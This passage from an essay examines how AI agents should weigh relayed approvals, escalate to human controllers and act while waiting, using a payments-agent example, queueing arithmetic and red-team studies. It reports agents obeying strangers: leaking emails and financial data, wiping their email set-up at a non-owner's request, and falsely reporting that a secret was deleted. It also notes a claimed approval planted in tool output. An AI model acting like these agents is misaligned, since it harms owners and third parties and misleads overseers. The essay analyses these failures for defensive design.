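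Developers' published rules support this distinction. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, asks Claude not to undermine "appropriately sanctioned humans" who act as a check on AI, but says that supporting oversight doesn't mean doing whatever individual users say. An order's authority therefore depends on whether the person has the right to give it, and claiming that right does not establish it. Similarly, under the rule in OpenAI's early Model Spec, a line in a tool's output saying that the controller approved the payment is information to consider, not an order to pay.

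Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgment to fixed rules, but they favour rules when mistakes would have severe consequences or when flexibility would encourage manipulation. Both conditions apply to large payments, so it seems reasonable to give the payments agent a fixed rule to confirm relayed approvals with their source.

### Agents that obeyed strangers

Agents don't reliably make this distinction for themselves. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5 their own email accounts, a chat server and the ability to run commands on a computer. Each agent had an owner who controlled its set-up and permissions, but other people could talk to it too. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave. Shapira and colleagues warn that "displayed identity should not be conflated with verified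 authority."

The agents obeyed most requests from people who were not their owners, as long as the requests didn't look harmful. One researcher claimed to be in a hurry and asked an agent for a list of emails. The agent returned 124 records, mostly unrelated to the researcher, and later the full text of nine emails. Another agent refused to reveal a Social Security number but then passed on the whole email containing it, along with a bank account number. A thief could use this kind of information to write a more convincing letter to the payments agent.

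In another case, an agent asked for approval, but from the wrong person. A researcher who didn't own the agent had emailed it a secret and wanted the email deleted. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it proposed wiping its email set-up, which it called the "nuclear" option. It checked twice that the researcher agreed, then went ahead, cutting off its access to an account its owner had spent considerable effort setting up. The agent reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still on the provider's server.

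The agent already had a confirmation step, but that alone did not prevent this. The request should have gone to the owner, who had the authority to refuse it and would have borne the loss.

Shapira and colleagues were looking for examples of failure, so these cases don't show how often agents obey strangers. The agents did refuse some requests. One became suspicious when a stranger asked it to arrange a meeting with its owner, though it still revealed the owner's private email address. Later models may also do better, as most did in Basta and colleagues' account test, but those models could rely on a system message to confirm a user's identity, which agents reading ordinary email and chat usually can't.

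### Reviewers with too many cases

Even an honest authority with good information can decide only a limited number of cases. Shapira and colleagues found that their agents often asked their owners for detailed instructions even after being told to act independently. The same agents didn't ask when a stranger wanted their email, so how many questions an agent asks doesn't show whether it is asking the right ones.

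Scientists may soon face a similar shortage of reviewers. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) says the biggest question AI agents raise for science policy is how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas. It also calls for new ways to sustain peer review.

Waiting times grow very quickly as a reviewer approaches full capacity. Suppose the controller can settle an average of μ cases a day and λ arrive. In the simplest queueing model, where cases arrive at random and take varying amounts of time, the average case takes 1/(μ − λ) days to settle. An extra case also delays those behind it, and the total delay it causes is μ/(μ − λ)² days. With a capacity of ten cases a day, this gives:

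| Cases arriving per day | Average days to settle a case | Total delay caused by an extra case, in days |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 1 | 10 |
| 9.5 | 2 | 40 |

The cost of escalating should include the delay it causes to other cases. Suppose the controller's time costs 4 per case and each day of delay to any case costs 1. At eight cases a day, escalating costs 6.5, so even a controller who is always right is worth consulting only when the probability is between 0.65 and 0.935. At nine cases a day, escalating costs 14, which is more than the payments agent could lose on average by making the best decision without help, so the agent should not escalate until the queue shrinks. If it counted only the delay to its own case, it would put the cost at 5 and keep escalating.

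Overload can also make the controller's decisions worse. If rushing raised the controller's chance of accepting a false change from 1% to 20%, the expected loss from false acceptances at a probability of 0.903 would rise from about 0.1 to 1.9. A controller who approved everything without reading it would make escalation pointless, although every case would still have a human decision on record.

Combining cases that depend on the same fact can reduce the load. The complaints in DeepMind's first study were largely about one flaw in the grader, so a single review could have settled most of them. If 30 invoices depend on the same change of bank details, the controller needs to see only one question. A company should also limit how many cases one outside party can generate, or a thief could hide a real fraud among many harmless disputes. The limit shouldn't apply to urgent warnings that come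 with strong evidence.

### What to do while waiting

While it waits for the controller, the payments agent should avoid doing anything it can't undo. It can hold the disputed payment, continue with other invoices, and prepare both versions of the payment so that it can send the right one as soon as the controller answers. It should mark the new account as disputed in any record that other agents use. Otherwise the ledger agent might copy the disputed number into the supplier file, as the agents in DeepMind's study copied invalid proofs from the library.

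Holding the payment is worthwhile only for a limited time. At a probability of 0.903, refusing the change has an expected loss of about 9. If each day of waiting adds a loss of 1 and the controller is always right, waiting is better than refusing as long as the agent expects an answer within nine days. The time it has already waited matters only as evidence of how much longer the answer will take.

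A long silence may mean that nobody is reading the messages. Suppose there is a 20% chance that nobody monitors the channel, and that a monitored channel has an 80% chance of producing an answer on any given day. A day without an answer is five times as likely if the channel is unmonitored. The odds that nobody is reading rise from 1:4 to 5:4 after one silent day and 25:4 after two, a probability of 86%. By then, the agent should try another route, such as the controller's deputy. A better system would automatically acknowledge each message and give a time when a person will look at it, although the acknowledgement wouldn't prove that a person will.

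The company should also decide in advance what happens if the deadline passes without an answer. For a change of bank details, silence should count as a refusal, and the agent should leave the invoice unpaid. If silence counted as approval, a thief could get a false account accepted by keeping the controller busy. The opposite default may be right where inaction is more dangerous. An agent monitoring a chemical plant, for example, might have to shut down a pump on an unconfirmed report of a leak, because it can restart the pump if the report is false.
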